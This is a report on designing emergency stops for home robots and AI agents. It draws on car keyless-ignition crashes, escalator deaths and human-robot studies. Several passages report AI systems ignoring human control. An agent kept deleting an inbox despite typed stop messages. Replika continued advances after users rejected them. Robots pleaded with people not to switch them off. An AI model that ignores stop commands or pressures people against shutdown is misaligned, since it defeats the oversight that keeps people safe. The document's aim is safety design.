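So the speed and force limits have to come first. Halving the speed roughly halves the distance the robot covers while the person reacts and cuts its kinetic energy to a quarter.

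Arms need limits even more than legs do. 1X lists a hand speed of 8 metres per second for NEO. At that speed, a hand covers half a metre in about 0.06 seconds, before most people would have perceived the movement, so a stop button can't prevent the blow. NEO's soft body and low-inertia drives are meant to make a blow less harmful, and 1X reports a head injury score below 250, on a scale that comes from car crash testing.

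Force limits have already protected someone who could not easily have pressed a button. *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia* (2026) describes people with little use of their limbs steering a Stretch robot with muscle signals. After a steering error, the robot's arm and wrist touched a user's torso but caused no injury. Stretch limits the current to its motors, so its joints stop when they meet too much resistance.

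### Eight ways to stop a robot

The table compares eight controls for a robot that moves around a home. The ratings are design judgements, since no experiment has compared all eight.

| Control | Reach | Noise | Disability | Children | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button on the robot | Only next to the robot | No effect | Difficult for anyone who can't approach it | Easy to understand, if low enough | Can't go missing |
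| Carried remote | Most of the home | No effect | Good if it suits the person's grip, or fits on a wheelchair | May carry it off | Easy to mislay |
| Wall button | One room | No effect | Good at a suitable height | Good at a suitable height | Can't go missing |
| Voice | Within earshot of the robot | Often fails | Helps people who can't use their hands, but not those who can't speak clearly | May be hard to recognise | Nothing to lose |
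| Gesture | Within the camera's view | No effect | Requires arm movement | Play may trigger it | Nothing to lose |
| Phone app | Anywhere with a connection | No effect | Difficult with a tremor or poor sight | A locked phone is useless | Phones go missing or run flat |
| Tether key | As far as the cord | No effect | A slight pull is enough, but the cord may tangle | The cord can be a strangling hazard | A missing key should keep the robot still |
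| Hold-to-run control | In the hand throughout | No effect | Tiring or impossible with a weak grip | Letting go is easy, but a bystander can't do it | Dropping it stops the robot |

A button on the body is the one control that every visitor can find, but manufacturers put it in different places. Pepper's is on its back, just below the neck, and TIAGo's is on its base (Sienkiewicz and Indurkhya, 2026, *Equanimity in HRI*). Someone facing Pepper has to reach around it, and someone with a bad back may not be able to bend down to TIAGo's base.

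To press a single button on the chest, a person has to come within arm's length of the robot. On average, Gao and colleagues' participants did not let the robot come that close when its arms were out. A large home robot should therefore have one button on the front and another on the back, both outside the sweep of the arms and within reach of a child or a seated adult.

A remote saves the person from walking to a button, but only if they are carrying it. One left in a kitchen drawer is harder to find than a button on the wall. A wristband or pendant is better, particularly for someone who lives alone with the robot. Range is not much of a problem in an ordinary flat. *Athena* (2026), a rescue robot project, tested its wireless stop a thousand times in each of five situations, including through a building wall at 12 metres. The stop worked reliably in all five, though in the worst case the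 delay doubled the human reaction time.

Wall buttons suit rooms where the robot does its riskiest work, such as the kitchen. The best place for one is beside the door, where someone backing away from the robot is likely to end up. The button needs a radio link to the robot because the robot moves around.

**Voice** is the most natural way to call for a stop, but Sienkiewicz and Indurkhya note that it is often unreliable. iCreateRobot's *XiaoZhi AI User Guide*, for a small voice-controlled robot, warns people not to tell the robot to "keep moving", because continuous movement may cause recognition errors and make the robot difficult to stop. If that happens, the guide says to press a button on the robot.

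A microphone on the person's wrist would be closer to their mouth than to the robot's motors. *Anytime, Anywhere* (2023) demonstrates this with a smartwatch. Users said "stop" while a robot was moving cubes, placed a cube themselves, and then sent the robot back to work. This took 22.8 seconds on average, but that includes the time users spent on their own task, so we can't tell from it how fast the robot stopped.

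**Gesture** has a similar appeal, because people already hold up a palm when they want someone to stop. But the robot's cameras have to detect the hand, and its software has to recognise the gesture. A person with a trapped arm or an armful of shopping can't make it. Like the app and the voice command, a gesture should only pause the robot.

**Tether keys** are familiar from treadmills, where a cord connects the key to the runner's clothes and the belt stops if the key is pulled out. This would suit a robot that supports someone as they walk, because the person might fall before they can press anything, but not a robot that works across the room.

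A hold-to-run control stops the robot when the person lets go, so they don't have to walk to the robot or reach for a button. Bu and colleagues chose one for their robotic rubbish bins because they thought a physical button made little sense on a moving robot. This kind of control works only while somebody is driving the robot, so it suits a remote operator or an owner teaching a new task. A robot that does chores on its own needs a different kind of stop, and a bystander needs a separate button in either case.

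### People who cannot press a button

For some disabled people, the control that steers the robot may be the only one they can use. In the study with Stretch, the physical stop was on the robot's head, for a researcher or caregiver to press. That works in a supervised trial, but someone who wants the robot so they can spend an afternoon alone needs a stop they can operate themselves.

*A Human-Machine Interface Based on an EOG and a Gyroscope* describes one alternative, a home-service robot that people control with eye signals and head movements. Its screen has one large stop button, which the researchers tested separately from the other buttons. Participants had up to five seconds to click it after it flashed. A robot moving at half a metre per second travels 2.5 metres in that time, so a designer would need the actual response times before relying on such a control.

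People who can press a button may not be able to reach it. *Eye-tracking-Driven Shared Control for Robotic Arms* (2025) reports a participant's complaint that the emergency stop was poorly positioned. The manufacturer should let the buyer plug in a switch they already use, such as a chin switch or a pad on a wheelchair headrest. The switch should connect to the safety controller rather than to the AI.

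Children are easier to accommodate, at least when they only have to press a button. *Real-Time Service Robot Replanning via Simple Button Interaction* (2026) describes a trial with 133 users in which a robot took orders and served them. Users of all ages, including children, were able to press a single button to tell the robot that something was wrong. The button made the robot replan its task rather than stop, so the trial provides no evidence of what a frightened child would do.

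### What manufacturers document

The least information is available for the most advanced consumer product, 1X's NEO. Its specifications list control by voice, phone app and virtual-reality headset, as well as response to gestures, but no emergency stop. NEO may well have one, since a product page leaves out details that a manual would include, but buyers comparing robots ought to be able to find out where the stop is and how far the robot travels after someone presses it.

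Hello Robot's *Stretch 4 Safety Guide* describes an illuminated button on the robot's head. A tap disables the main joints, and holding the button for more than two seconds re-enables them. The light flashes after the tap. This design makes stopping the robot easier than restarting it. But a frightened person may hold the button down, so an assessor should check that one long press can't stop the robot and then restart it.

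Hello Robot says that the button is not equivalent to an industrial emergency stop and comes with no safety guarantee. It also says that Stretch is not certified for home use by consumers, and that an experienced operator should always keep the button within reach.

Several manufacturers separate pausing from emergency stopping. SoftBank Robotics' *How do I stop the machine in an emergency*, for a commercial cleaning robot, tells users to save the emergency button for emergencies and pause with the ordinary start/stop button. FFTAI's *After Operation Completion* uses the "Stand" button on a humanoid's remote as a pause and reserves the emergency stop for situations such as abnormal movement, an electrical fault or a robot that is about to fall. An untrained person would probably struggle to recognise that a humanoid is about to fall and press a button before it does.

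Two stops on one machine can also do different things. On a four-legged robot from Rainbow Robotics, a button on the rear makes the joints resist movement, so the robot may sink to the ground. The emergency button in the app cuts power to all the motors, and Rainbow Robotics warns that the robot may then slide or roll on a slope. These two stops, like NimbRo's, suit a trained crew better than a household.

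Some robots come with more than one stop control. Rainbow Robotics' *E‑Stop Basics* covers a research robot that comes with both a stop button and a remote stop. At Robot House, a university research home, the robot Care-O-bot has stop buttons on its body and a wireless stop, and it also halts if the wireless stop disconnects. Robot House's *Releasing the emergency stop* warns that the robot may still have its old destination stored after a reset and start moving there immediately. Having one control on the robot and another that a person can carry keeps a stop within reach, but whoever resets the robot still has to remember where it was going.

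## What people think will stop a robot or an AI agent

A stop control within reach helps only people who know what it does. Someone who hasn't read the manual relies on a mental model, which is a belief about how the device behaves and what each control does. According to *Why robots should be technical* (2020), people form their first model of an unfamiliar thing from expectations and past experience, then revise it as they go along. An emergency can easily happen before they have revised it.

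Studies that ask untrained people how they would stop a home robot or an AI agent are hard to find. *Why robots should be technical* reports an online survey on whether technical explanations improve people's mental models of robots, but the survey was not about stopping them. Designers therefore have to rely on incident reports and on devices with a longer history of use, especially cars that start with a push button.

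### Habits that people bring from other devices

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) classifies 695 reported incidents involving AI agents, a term that here includes chatbots and smart speakers. In 81 incidents, users could not easily pause, redirect or constrain the system. In 42, an attempt to stop it or hand over to a human did not restore human control. The two counts can overlap, and because they cover only reported incidents, they do not measure how often stops fail. Users who regained control generally did so by a different route from the one they used to give instructions.

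**Pulling the plug** works on anything that needs mains power. In one incident, an Amazon Alexa in Germany began playing music at full volume at 2 am while its owner was away. He couldn't stop it from his phone, so the music played until the neighbours called the police, who entered the flat and unplugged it. Unplugging a battery-powered robot's dock only stops the charging, and 1X's NEO could carry on for hours.

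Unplugging a desktop computer stops an agent that runs on it, but not a cloud agent, which runs on a company's servers. Switching off the router is also unreliable. It cuts a home computer's agent off from online accounts, but a cloud agent keeps working and a robot may continue with whatever it can do offline.

People hold down the power button when a phone or laptop freezes. On a robot, a long hold wastes time, since a machine moving at half a metre per second covers 1.5 metres in three seconds. On Hello Robot's Stretch, a long press is counterproductive because it re-enables the joints. Switching off a phone stops an agent only if the agent is running on the phone.

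Closing an app has different effects on products that look alike. A robot vacuum's app is a remote control, so closing it normally leaves the vacuum cleaning. With a chatbot, closing the window is usually enough. Wang and colleagues note that a journalist could at least close the window when Microsoft's Bing chatbot kept declaring its love for him. People who learn this from chatbots will expect it to work on an agent that carries out tasks in the background, but Perez warns that a stop at one point may leave the activity running elsewhere.

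**Saying "stop"** is reasonable to try with a machine that talks. *Why robots should be technical* argues that presenting social robots as human-like leads people to apply what they know about dealing with humans. But a machine can receive an objection and still carry on. Users of the companion chatbot Replika reported that its sexual advances continued, and sometimes intensified, after they explicitly rejected them. Willison (2026) reproduces an exchange in which typed stop messages failed to halt an agent that was deleting an inbox. Wang and colleagues explain that a prohibition typed into a prompt reaches the agent through the same channel as every other instruction, so the agent weighs it as one more request.

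Stepping in front of a machine to stop it works with lift doors and with a slow vacuum that has a bumper. Of the habits in this section, it is the only one that endangers the person when it fails. A walking humanoid may need about a second to halt, and its cameras may be pointing away from the person.

Grabbing the mouse is the nearest equivalent for an agent that works on the user's own screen. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) distinguishes interruption, which pauses or stops the agent, from takeover, in which the user takes direct control of the task. Someone who grabs the mouse probably expects both at once.

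### What happened when cars lost their keys

Keyless ignition is the best-documented case of an old habit failing to work with a new stop control. Drivers used to switch off an engine by turning a key, but in a keyless car, which detects a coded fob, they usually press a button. Production of keyless vehicles for the American market grew from about 5,000 in the 2002 model year to over 1.2 million in 2008, according to *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Theft Protection and Rollaway Prevention* (2011), a rule proposed by NHTSA, the US road safety regulator.

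On some models, pressing the button briefly stopped the engine when the car was parked, but when the car was moving, the driver had to hold it for up to three seconds. Manufacturers added the delay so that a driver who bumped the button would not shut off the engine while driving. At 30 metres per second (about 67 miles per hour), a car travels 90 metres in three seconds.

In July 2007, a Toyota Camry in California accelerated out of control and hit a Honda Accord, killing the Accord's driver. The Camry's driver told investigators that he had pressed the power button several times. He did not know that he had to hold it down.

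In the better-known crash, near San Diego on 28 August 2009, a borrowed Lexus ES 350 ran off the end of a highway at very high speed, and four people died. The driver had served 19 years in the California Highway Patrol. The accelerator had apparently caught on a floor mat made for another model. NHTSA's investigator listed the ignition button, which had to be held for three seconds to stop the engine, among the other significant factors and noted that the dashboard had no notice of the delay. This crash is weaker evidence about what drivers believe, because NHTSA's account does not establish whether the driver tried the button.

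NASA engineers who studied Toyota's cars for the regulator explained that in an emergency, people fall back on the procedure they have practised most, which here was a brief press. Each press ended long before the required three seconds, so repeated presses did nothing, and drivers lost one way to end the acceleration. The button did not cause the acceleration, and NASA found no evidence that an electronic fault did, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation, which named sticking and trapped pedals as the known mechanical causes.

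Complaints from other drivers fit this account. One driver, whose car kept accelerating after passing another vehicle, recalled trying the brakes, the power button, the cruise control lever and neutral, all without success. People evidently try several guesses quickly, so designers have good reason to make more than one of them stop the machine.

NHTSA concluded that drivers expect the ignition button to behave the same way whether the car is moving or parked. It acknowledged that the complaints were not a random sample, that most had no follow-up investigation, and that it could not confirm that the type of ignition had contributed to each crash. It gave no figure for how many drivers knew about the long hold. The case for a mismatch between habit and design is convincing, but these records can't be used to calculate how common the misunderstanding was.

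### How the standards responded

In January 2011, the engineering society SAE published a voluntary guideline, *Keyless Ignition Control Design*. It allowed carmakers to require that drivers of a moving car hold the button for between half a second and two seconds to stop the engine. It also required the engine to stop after two or three presses in a row, which the Camry's driver had tried.

NHTSA's proposal that December was stricter about timing. A half-second hold would have to stop the engine in any car, moving or parked, within a second of the first push. The proposal was less forgiving of drivers who pressed the button repeatedly, because it left out the rule on repeated presses. NHTSA reasoned that a driver who used the half-second hold every day would have no need to press repeatedly.

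This is plausible for the car's owner but doubtful for someone who has just borrowed it, as the driver of the Lexus had. NHTSA itself had seen cars that start with a 60-millisecond tap, and a driver who tapped that briefly would still fail to stop the engine, a mistake that SAE's rule would catch.

There was also little public evidence for the half-second figure. NHTSA took it from the low end of SAE's range, and SAE's committee had relied on its members' experience and on company studies whose data it never saw. Advocates (2012), a road safety group, supported the proposal's purpose but objected that some of its details fell short of comprehensive safety rules for keyless ignition.

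NHTSA and some manufacturers also disagreed about what the button should do. These manufacturers had it shift the car into neutral but leave the engine running, because a car loses power steering and power braking when its engine is off. NHTSA objected that a driver who has just tried to shut off the engine and can still hear it may be confused and do something unwanted. A home humanoid that takes a step or crouches after somebody presses its stop button may confuse people in the same way.

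The international standard came eight years later. ISO (2019) acknowledged that some drivers may have difficulty understanding keyless systems, and that designs differed between manufacturers and even between models from the same manufacturer. NHTSA's *Rulemaking Status Report* (2024) listed the American rule as unfinished 13 years after the proposal, with a supplementary proposal due in summer 2025. A letter from Senator Markey's office (2025) complained that NHTSA had still not published it. NHTSA's consumer page, *Keyless Ignition Systems*, warns about drivers who do not know how to shut down the engine in an emergency on the road.

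The delay occurred even though the fix for the button was cheap. NHTSA expected most manufacturers to need only a software change, and calculated that its whole package would pay for itself if it prevented one serious injury in three years. Something similar is now happening with electric door handles. Walford (2026), in *NHTSA*, reports that the regulator plans to require a "robust and obvious door egress system" in all new vehicles. Robot manufacturers would do better to agree on one stopping action before their products diverge, because a regulator may take more than a decade to require one.

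### Symbols, colours and labels

ISO's red button on a yellow background is familiar from escalators and petrol stations, but people may not recognise it on a robot. Red also marks the standby button on many television remotes, and a red light can mean that a device is recording, charging or faulty. The usual power symbol, a circle broken by a short line, is a poor choice for an emergency stop because it appears on buttons that switch things on as well as off.

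A safety symbol passes a common American test, from ANSI's standard Z535.3, if at least 85% of people tested understand it and no more than 5% mistake it for something dangerously different. For a stop button, the dangerous mistake would be thinking that it starts the robot or releases the robot's grip. Manufacturers should run this test with people like a household's visitors, including children and people who do not read the local language.

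Passing such a test isn't enough. Drivers understood that the ignition button switched off the engine, but they didn't know that it worked differently while the car was moving, and no symbol for "stop" would have made that clear. An assessor should therefore have people stop a moving robot as well as say what the button means.

Words printed beside the button can help if there are only a few. "STOP: PRESS" takes only a moment to read. If the label needs a second sentence about how long to hold the button or what to do if the robot is moving, the manufacturer should change the button.

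### Making the likely guesses work

The next table turns the habits described above into design responses. They are recommendations, because no experiment has compared them.

| What the person does | Home robot | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Presses again and again | Every press means stop, and no number of presses restarts the robot | The same |
| Holds the button down | The robot stops at the first contact, and holding changes nothing | The same |
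| Closes the app | A notice with a stop control stays on the phone's lock screen | The task stops, or the same kind of notice stays visible |
| Says or types "stop" | A simple word detector outside the AI pauses all movement | Software outside the model intercepts the message and suspends the agent's tools |
| Gets in the way | The robot is already moving slowly, and sensors trigger a protective stop | Any use of the mouse or keyboard suspends the agent |
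| Pulls the plug | A docked robot stays put until someone starts it | An agent on a home computer stays stopped when the power returns |

The row on repeated presses is the most important because of the Camry crash. Many household power buttons are toggles, so two quick presses would stop the robot and start it again. A button with a mechanical latch avoids this because pressing it again does nothing.

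Designers have good reason to make a car ignore a short button press, but not to make a home robot do so if it stops safely. NHTSA suggested that better button placement could prevent many accidental shutdowns in cars, and it could also prevent them in a robot whose button sits where people lean on it.

Intercepting the word "stop" will cause some false pauses, for example when a user tells an agent not to stop until it has finished. The software can reduce false pauses by reacting only to short messages that contain little besides "stop". Like the other voice and app controls, this one should only pause the machine and never replace the emergency stop.

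Designers should treat stepping in front of the robot differently from the other guesses. The robot should stop for anyone in its way, but the manufacturer should never advertise this as a way to stop it. A child who learns that the robot always stops will make a game of blocking it, and may then try the same thing on the stairs or with a robot mower.

### One word for one effect

Neither the car investigations nor the incident records measure whether people tell "stop", "pause", "cancel", "sleep" and "off" apart. Manufacturers should assume that many do not, and give each word a single meaning across the button, the app, the voice commands and the manual:

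- **Pause** suspends the job, and anyone can resume it.
- **Cancel** abandons the job but leaves the machine ready for another.
- **Stop** is the emergency stop, which lasts until somebody deliberately resets it.
- **Off** shuts the machine down and suspends its schedule, so that it cannot start by itself overnight.

The word "Sleep" is best avoided on a robot because a sleeping computer wakes at a touch, and people may not expect a 30-kilogram machine to wake when a dog brushes against it.

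"Stop" is ambiguous for an AI agent even if the user and the designer agree that it means now. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* notes that the system might abort at once or finish the current step, and may need a safe way to roll back. The designer has to choose one behaviour for each kind of task. The button can then simply be labelled "Stop", and the screen can report afterwards whether the last step was completed.

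Settings can also do less than users expect. Wang and colleagues describe users who had disabled ChatGPT's memory and personalisation, but ChatGPT still addressed them by first names it had inferred from earlier conversations. In another case, Microsoft's Copilot kept returning stored content from more than 20,000 code repositories after their owners had made them private. A switch marked "off" should turn off everything an ordinary person would expect it to, or have a narrower name.

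Designers can check the wording by showing people a robot in each state and asking what it will do if nobody touches it for an hour. If someone expects a paused vacuum to stay still, but it will resume on schedule, the product has a fault.

### Showing that the stop was received

The angle of a physical car key showed whether the engine was running, and the key would not come out unless the car was in park. Keyless systems removed both cues. One owner left a 2007 Lexus LS 460 running in the garage, went to bed, and woke at about 2:15 am to a carbon monoxide alarm. The owner of an Audi A6 pressed the ignition button twice and got out, but the car was still in drive and rolled forward. It dragged the owner across a kerb and stopped on their foot.

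NHTSA had only four complaints about carbon monoxide in ten years, and six about cars that rolled away, which is too few to show how often such incidents happen. But the complaints do show that a quiet, stationary machine can look switched off when it isn't. A robot waiting for its next instruction looks much the same as one that has latched in a safe state.

The robot should give separate signals when it receives the stop command and when it reaches the safe state. With a click or tone within about a fifth of a second, the person knows the press has worked, even though the robot may need another second to halt and several more to crouch. Without that signal, they may think the button is broken and grab the robot's arm. A different, lasting signal should then show that the robot is safe to approach.

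Sienkiewicz and Indurkhya recommend combining sound, light and vibration for critical alerts. They also suggest a light on the robot's head to show that it is thinking, so the light that shows it has stopped must look quite different. NHTSA preferred loud warnings because it thought drivers too easily ignored dashboard messages. For a stopped robot, a short sound followed by a steady light is enough, and a continuous alarm could make it hard to talk to a person trapped underneath.

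A remote control needs its own confirmation light, because the person holding it may be in another room. The light should change only when the robot's safety controller replies. If it changes as soon as the remote transmits, the person may think the robot received the signal when it was out of range.

Confirmation that an agent has stopped should come from the software that withdraws its permissions, because a message from the model is only as reliable as the model. The screen should also list what the agent had already done and which actions were still waiting. Wang and colleagues report a case in which an attacker queued instructions for a trading agent, and nobody noticed them until about $106,200 in cryptocurrency had left the wallet.

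### Practising during setup

*Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI systems, calls for a stop function that, like ISO's emergency stop, overrides other functions and stays in effect until someone deliberately resets it. It also calls for developers to document that they have instructed potential users, since a sudden shutdown can create risks. A manufacturer could meet this requirement with a page in the manual, but some owners of keyless cars had manuals and still didn't know how to shut off the engine in an emergency.

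It is better to have people stop the machine themselves. During setup, the robot can walk slowly across an empty room and not start its first real job until somebody has pressed the button, seen the robot halt and reset it. The app can then invite everyone else in the household to do the same. An agent can start on a harmless task, such as sorting a folder of sample messages, and the owner can practice stopping it from the phone they would use in an emergency.

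NASA's explanation implies that one rehearsal will not replace a daily habit, so the emergency action should resemble the everyday one. This seems to conflict with the advice in ISO 10218 to keep a separate control for routine stops. A designer can follow both by using two buttons that each take one short press, and making the emergency button larger and impossible to confuse with the other. The robot could also ask for another practice stop every few months, ideally from whoever is at home.

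## Why people hesitate, false stops and safe restarting

A person can stand beside a clearly marked stop button, see someone in danger and still not press it. The best-documented recent case involves an escalator, which has one of the simplest kinds of emergency stop because anyone may press the button and it is usually safe to do so.

### The escalator at Davis station

Steven McCluskey fell near the bottom of a moving escalator at Davis station, just outside Boston, shortly before 5 a.m. on 27 February 2026. Braddish's *Escalator accident* reports that his coat caught in the machinery and tightened around his neck as he tried to unzip it, and that more than a dozen people walked past. Perez adds that they used the adjacent stairs, and that two of them pulled at McCluskey briefly before moving on. Nobody touched the marked stop button until a transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21,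 more than 20 minutes after the fall, and McCluskey died ten days later.

We can't tell from the video what the passers-by were thinking, and some may have thought he was drunk. Nobody called 911 for about 18 minutes, according to Elevator World's *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe* (2026), so a more visible button would not have solved the whole problem. But the two people who pulled at him evidently thought he needed help, and they still didn't press the button.

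General indifference doesn't explain hesitation well either. Perez cites a study of security camera footage in which at least one bystander stepped in during nine out of ten public conflicts. But a fight is easier to recognise as an emergency than a man lying still, and an onlooker already knows how to pull two people apart.

After the video came out in May, the Massachusetts Bay Transportation Authority (MBTA) began showing riders where the stop buttons are. Announcements on station screens told people to press the button and then call 911, according to Particle.news' *MBTA Rolls Out Escalator Safety PSAs After Davis Square Death*. On 31 July, the same escalator caught a woman's clothing. WHDH's *New video shows escalator injury at Davis Square T station* (2026) reports that the person ahead of her pressed the emergency stop. Perez puts the delay at about two minutes, and the woman escaped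 with a hand injury.

The campaign may well have helped, but one incident before it and one after it are too few to establish that. Local news had also been covering McCluskey's death for weeks, and the July rider had someone a few steps away. The advice is still easy to copy. City of Cambridge's *Escalator Safety* (2026) tells people to note where the buttons are as they approach an escalator. A host can take ten seconds to show a guest the button on the robot.

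Washington's transit authority once kept its escalator stop buttons unpublicised because it feared that pranksters would press them and make riders fall. Perez, citing a 1989 newspaper report, says the authority ordered prominent signs only after a rider was strangled by clothing caught in an escalator.

The fear of pranks was reasonable. In Los Angeles, Metro (2008) described a maintenance supervisor who had watched on security cameras as children shut down every escalator in a station, which staff then had to restart in person. But an obscure button makes real emergency stops less likely as well as false ones, so Washington was weighing the falls and staff time that false stops involve against a death.

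### What people do when a robot goes wrong

People have shown the same habit of helping by hand when using robots. For *Signal or 'Noise'* (2026), Stiber, Khan and colleagues left a coffee-making robot arm in a university hallway for about three weeks, with no barrier around it and no experimenter present. Forty-nine people used it and encountered 43 errors, such as a missing cup or a capsule the robot failed to pick up. Only some of the errors were deliberate.

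People visibly reacted to all but one of the errors. They smiled at 60% of them, talked during 49% and leaned in for a better look during 47%. Somebody physically helped the robot in 44% of cases.

People took an average of 18.8 seconds to react visibly after the error became recognisable. The standard deviation was 36.6 seconds, almost twice the mean, so a few very slow reactions probably raised the average and a typical reaction was quicker. Smiles counted as reactions, so the figure doesn't measure how long people take to press a stop button. Little was at stake, since reacting slowly usually meant only getting a cup of hot water. People would presumably respond faster to an arm swinging at them, as they did in the laboratory.

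The kinds of reaction matter more to a designer than the average time. When people lean in and help, their faces and hands are where the robot is about to move. Some people's help also made things worse because the robot could not recognise it. People got used to trouble too. In six of the 13 orders in which more than one thing went wrong, they disengaged, for instance by walking away or looking at a phone. A household that has lived with a clumsy robot for a month may pay little attention when it does something dangerous.

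People also mistook normal behaviour for errors. The robot gripped cups tightly by design, and some users thought it was malfunctioning. Sensible people will stop a home robot needlessly for the same reason.

Even a person whose job is to press the button can hesitate. In the dance workshops that *Somatic Safety* describes, one team member held a red button for each robot arm. During one improvisation, an arm bumped a dancer's back. The button holder's shoulders tensed and her hand hovered over the button, but she did not press it. She thought the dancer was taking the risk on purpose, and asked herself afterwards, "should I make the decision to shut it down?"

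In the incident with the dancer's thigh, the arm was replaying a movement recorded on the other robot, which stood in a different space. People in the room exchanged worried glances for about ten seconds, without speaking, before an operator pressed the button. She said "sorry" as she pressed it. She later said she had worried about spoiling the dancer's fun and had also feared she had not pressed the button properly, although the robot froze with a loud clunk.

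The team was small and had talked about not being overprotective towards its disabled dancers, which probably made stopping feel ruder. At home, a visiting daughter may similarly not want to interrupt the robot that is helping her father dress, particularly if he looks relaxed. The household should therefore agree in advance that anyone can stop the robot without giving a reason.

### Trusting the robot, or feeling sorry for it

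*Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) adopts an earlier definition of over-trust as trust that exceeds a system's actual reliability. Someone who over-trusts a robot will explain away a strange movement for longer.

The main experiments concern robots that guide people out of buildings. *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022) summarises its research group's earlier finding that people tend to follow such a robot in an emergency whatever mistakes it has already made. In the best-known experiment (Robinette et al., 2016), all 26 participants followed the robot when smoke filled a hallway, although half had just seen it navigate badly.

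However, *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (Nayyar, 2023) reports that in simulations, people often followed the crowd despite the robot's suggestions. Both results come from the same circle of researchers, and independent replications are hard to find. Following a robot through smoke also differs from letting one carry on when it could be stopped, because a person in smoke badly needs directions. The influence of other people seems most likely to carry over to home robots. If the owner ignores the robot's odd behaviour, guests are likely to ignore it too.

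Sympathy can also delay a stop. In *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interaction partners from switching the robot off?*, Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018) let people switch off a small humanoid after working with it. Forty-three of them heard the robot beg to stay on. Thirteen of these people left it running, and the other 30 took about twice as long to switch it off as people who had heard no plea. In an earlier experiment, Bartneck and colleagues (2007) found that people hesitated almost three times as long before switching off a robot that had seemed intelligent and agreeable as they did with one that had seemed neither.

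The two experiments support the same conclusion, but they used different robots and tested different things, so the later one does not replicate the earlier. Nobody was in danger in either. Pleading is unlikely to stop someone from shutting off a robot that they can see crushing a child's hand. The risk is in cases where people are unsure whether there is danger, because delaying a few seconds out of politeness could matter.

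A home robot should not plead or sound disappointed when someone presses its stop button. A language model that produces the robot's speech could come up with such lines even if the script leaves them out, so the safety controller should mute that speech as soon as someone presses the button and play a fixed sound instead.

### What a needless stop costs

We can understand hesitation as weighing the loss from a needless stop, F, against the loss from missing a real danger, M. As in the model that Helander and colleagues used, pressing stop is worthwhile once the odds that the danger is real exceed F/M. If missing the danger would be 1,000 times as bad as stopping needlessly, the person should press once the odds exceed 1 to 1,000, that is, at the first hint of trouble.

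People wait much longer than that partly because the consequences fall on different people. The person who presses the stop bears most of F, including the embarrassment, the argument with the owner and the half-finished dishes, while somebody else often bears M. For example, a rider who stops an escalator for a man who turns out to be fine annoys the other commuters, but would have lost nothing by walking on.

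A slow restart increases F, so the person waits for more evidence before pressing stop. Suppose the odds of real danger double with every half second that an arm keeps moving strangely. If F rises tenfold, the odds must also rise tenfold before pressing seems worthwhile, which takes another 3.3 doublings, or about 1.7 seconds. The table repeats this calculation, treating restart time as the only loss from a needless stop.

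| Time to restart | Extra wait before pressing | Extra distance at 0.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | None | None |
| 5 minutes | 1.2 s | 0.6 m |
| 10 minutes | 1.7 s | 0.8 m |
| 30 minutes | 2.5 s | 1.2 m |

The half-second doubling is an assumption, and experiments that vary the restart time and measure the wait are hard to find. The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. If the assumption is even roughly right, a tedious restart can add more delay than a larger button saves.

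False stops are a minor inconvenience for a household if restarting is quick. If 99 out of 100 presses are needless and each wastes a minute, the household loses 99 minutes in total, which is worthwhile if the other press prevents a broken wrist.

Training and rules don't eliminate hesitation. Pilots must abandon a landing and go around if their approach is unstable, but Perez cites a finding that they do so in only about 3% of such cases. A go-around takes time and fuel, and most unstable approaches presumably end in an ordinary landing, so pilots learn to carry on. Airlines have responded with automatic warnings that are hard to ignore. A home robot can go further and trigger a protective stop when it meets unexpected resistance, without waiting for a person to act.

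How the machine stops also affects F. An escalator's emergency stop is abrupt and can throw riders off their feet. For routine halts, Washington's escalators used a "glide stop" that brought them gently to rest within 60 inches (1.5 metres). If a robot spills the soup every time it stops, its owners will be reluctant to stop it. This is another reason to prefer a controlled halt wherever it is fast enough.

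### A pause for doubtful cases

A separate pause control gives people something to press when they are merely uneasy. Herrmann argues that most interventions should be exceptions after which the automated process resumes, whereas an emergency stop ends it. In his simplest example, a driver sees preschoolers approaching, halts the car's automatic parking and lets it continue once they have passed.

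A home robot's pause button should stop movement as quickly as is safe, need no code and let anyone in the room resume the job. It costs little to build. Its main drawback is that someone may press it in a real emergency, and someone else who didn't see what happened may then resume the job.

Three design details reduce that risk. Resuming should require a different button from pausing, so that a panicked double press cannot undo the pause. The pause should become a latched emergency stop if someone presses the pause button again or if there is any sign that a person is trapped, such as steady pressure on an arm.

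Some robots resume by themselves. The coffee robot that Stiber and colleagues built paused and spoke a warning when its camera detected a hand over the table, then carried on once the hand had gone. This is convenient, but the robot could also resume while a hand is still there, hidden from the camera behind the coffee machine. A robot strong enough to injure someone should wait for a person to restart it. Herrmann also wants users to see clearly when automatic operation has resumed, and a short tone before the first movement would signal this.

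Frequent automatic stops cause a different problem. The dancers' robot arms froze whenever a movement exceeded the manufacturer's limits, which repeatedly cut improvisations short. The dancers never found a fully satisfactory way to predict the freezes and ended up moving more slowly. *Somatic Safety* suggests that robots should signal that they are nearing a limit, for example through growing resistance, before they freeze. If a home robot halts for no visible reason several times a day, people will learn to press "resume" without looking. The learned monitor that Sun and colleagues tested would encourage the same habit if every warning stopped the robot. It would be less annoying if the robot slowed down at the first warning and stopped only if the warning persisted.

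### No blame for false stops

London's railway byelaws forbid anyone to activate an emergency system "without reasonable cause" and set a fine for doing so. The fine may deter bored teenagers, and it shouldn't apply to someone who honestly believed there was an emergency. But someone with two seconds to decide may remember only the fine and hesitate.

Perez points out that when everyone present can stop a machine, it may be impossible to work out afterwards who did it. A home robot could settle who is to blame by sending the owner a photograph of whoever pressed the button, but it shouldn't, because a babysitter who knows the parents will get the picture has one more reason to wait.

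The MBTA publicly praised the rider who stopped the escalator in July, according to Elevator World's *MBTA Escalator's Incident Resulting in Man's Death Sees Second Mishap* (2026). A manufacturer can take the same attitude to stops that turn out to be needless:

- The robot gives the same neutral confirmation whatever the reason for the press.
- The app records when the stop happened, which control triggered it and what the robot was doing, but not who pressed it.
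- Any question about the reason comes later and is optional.
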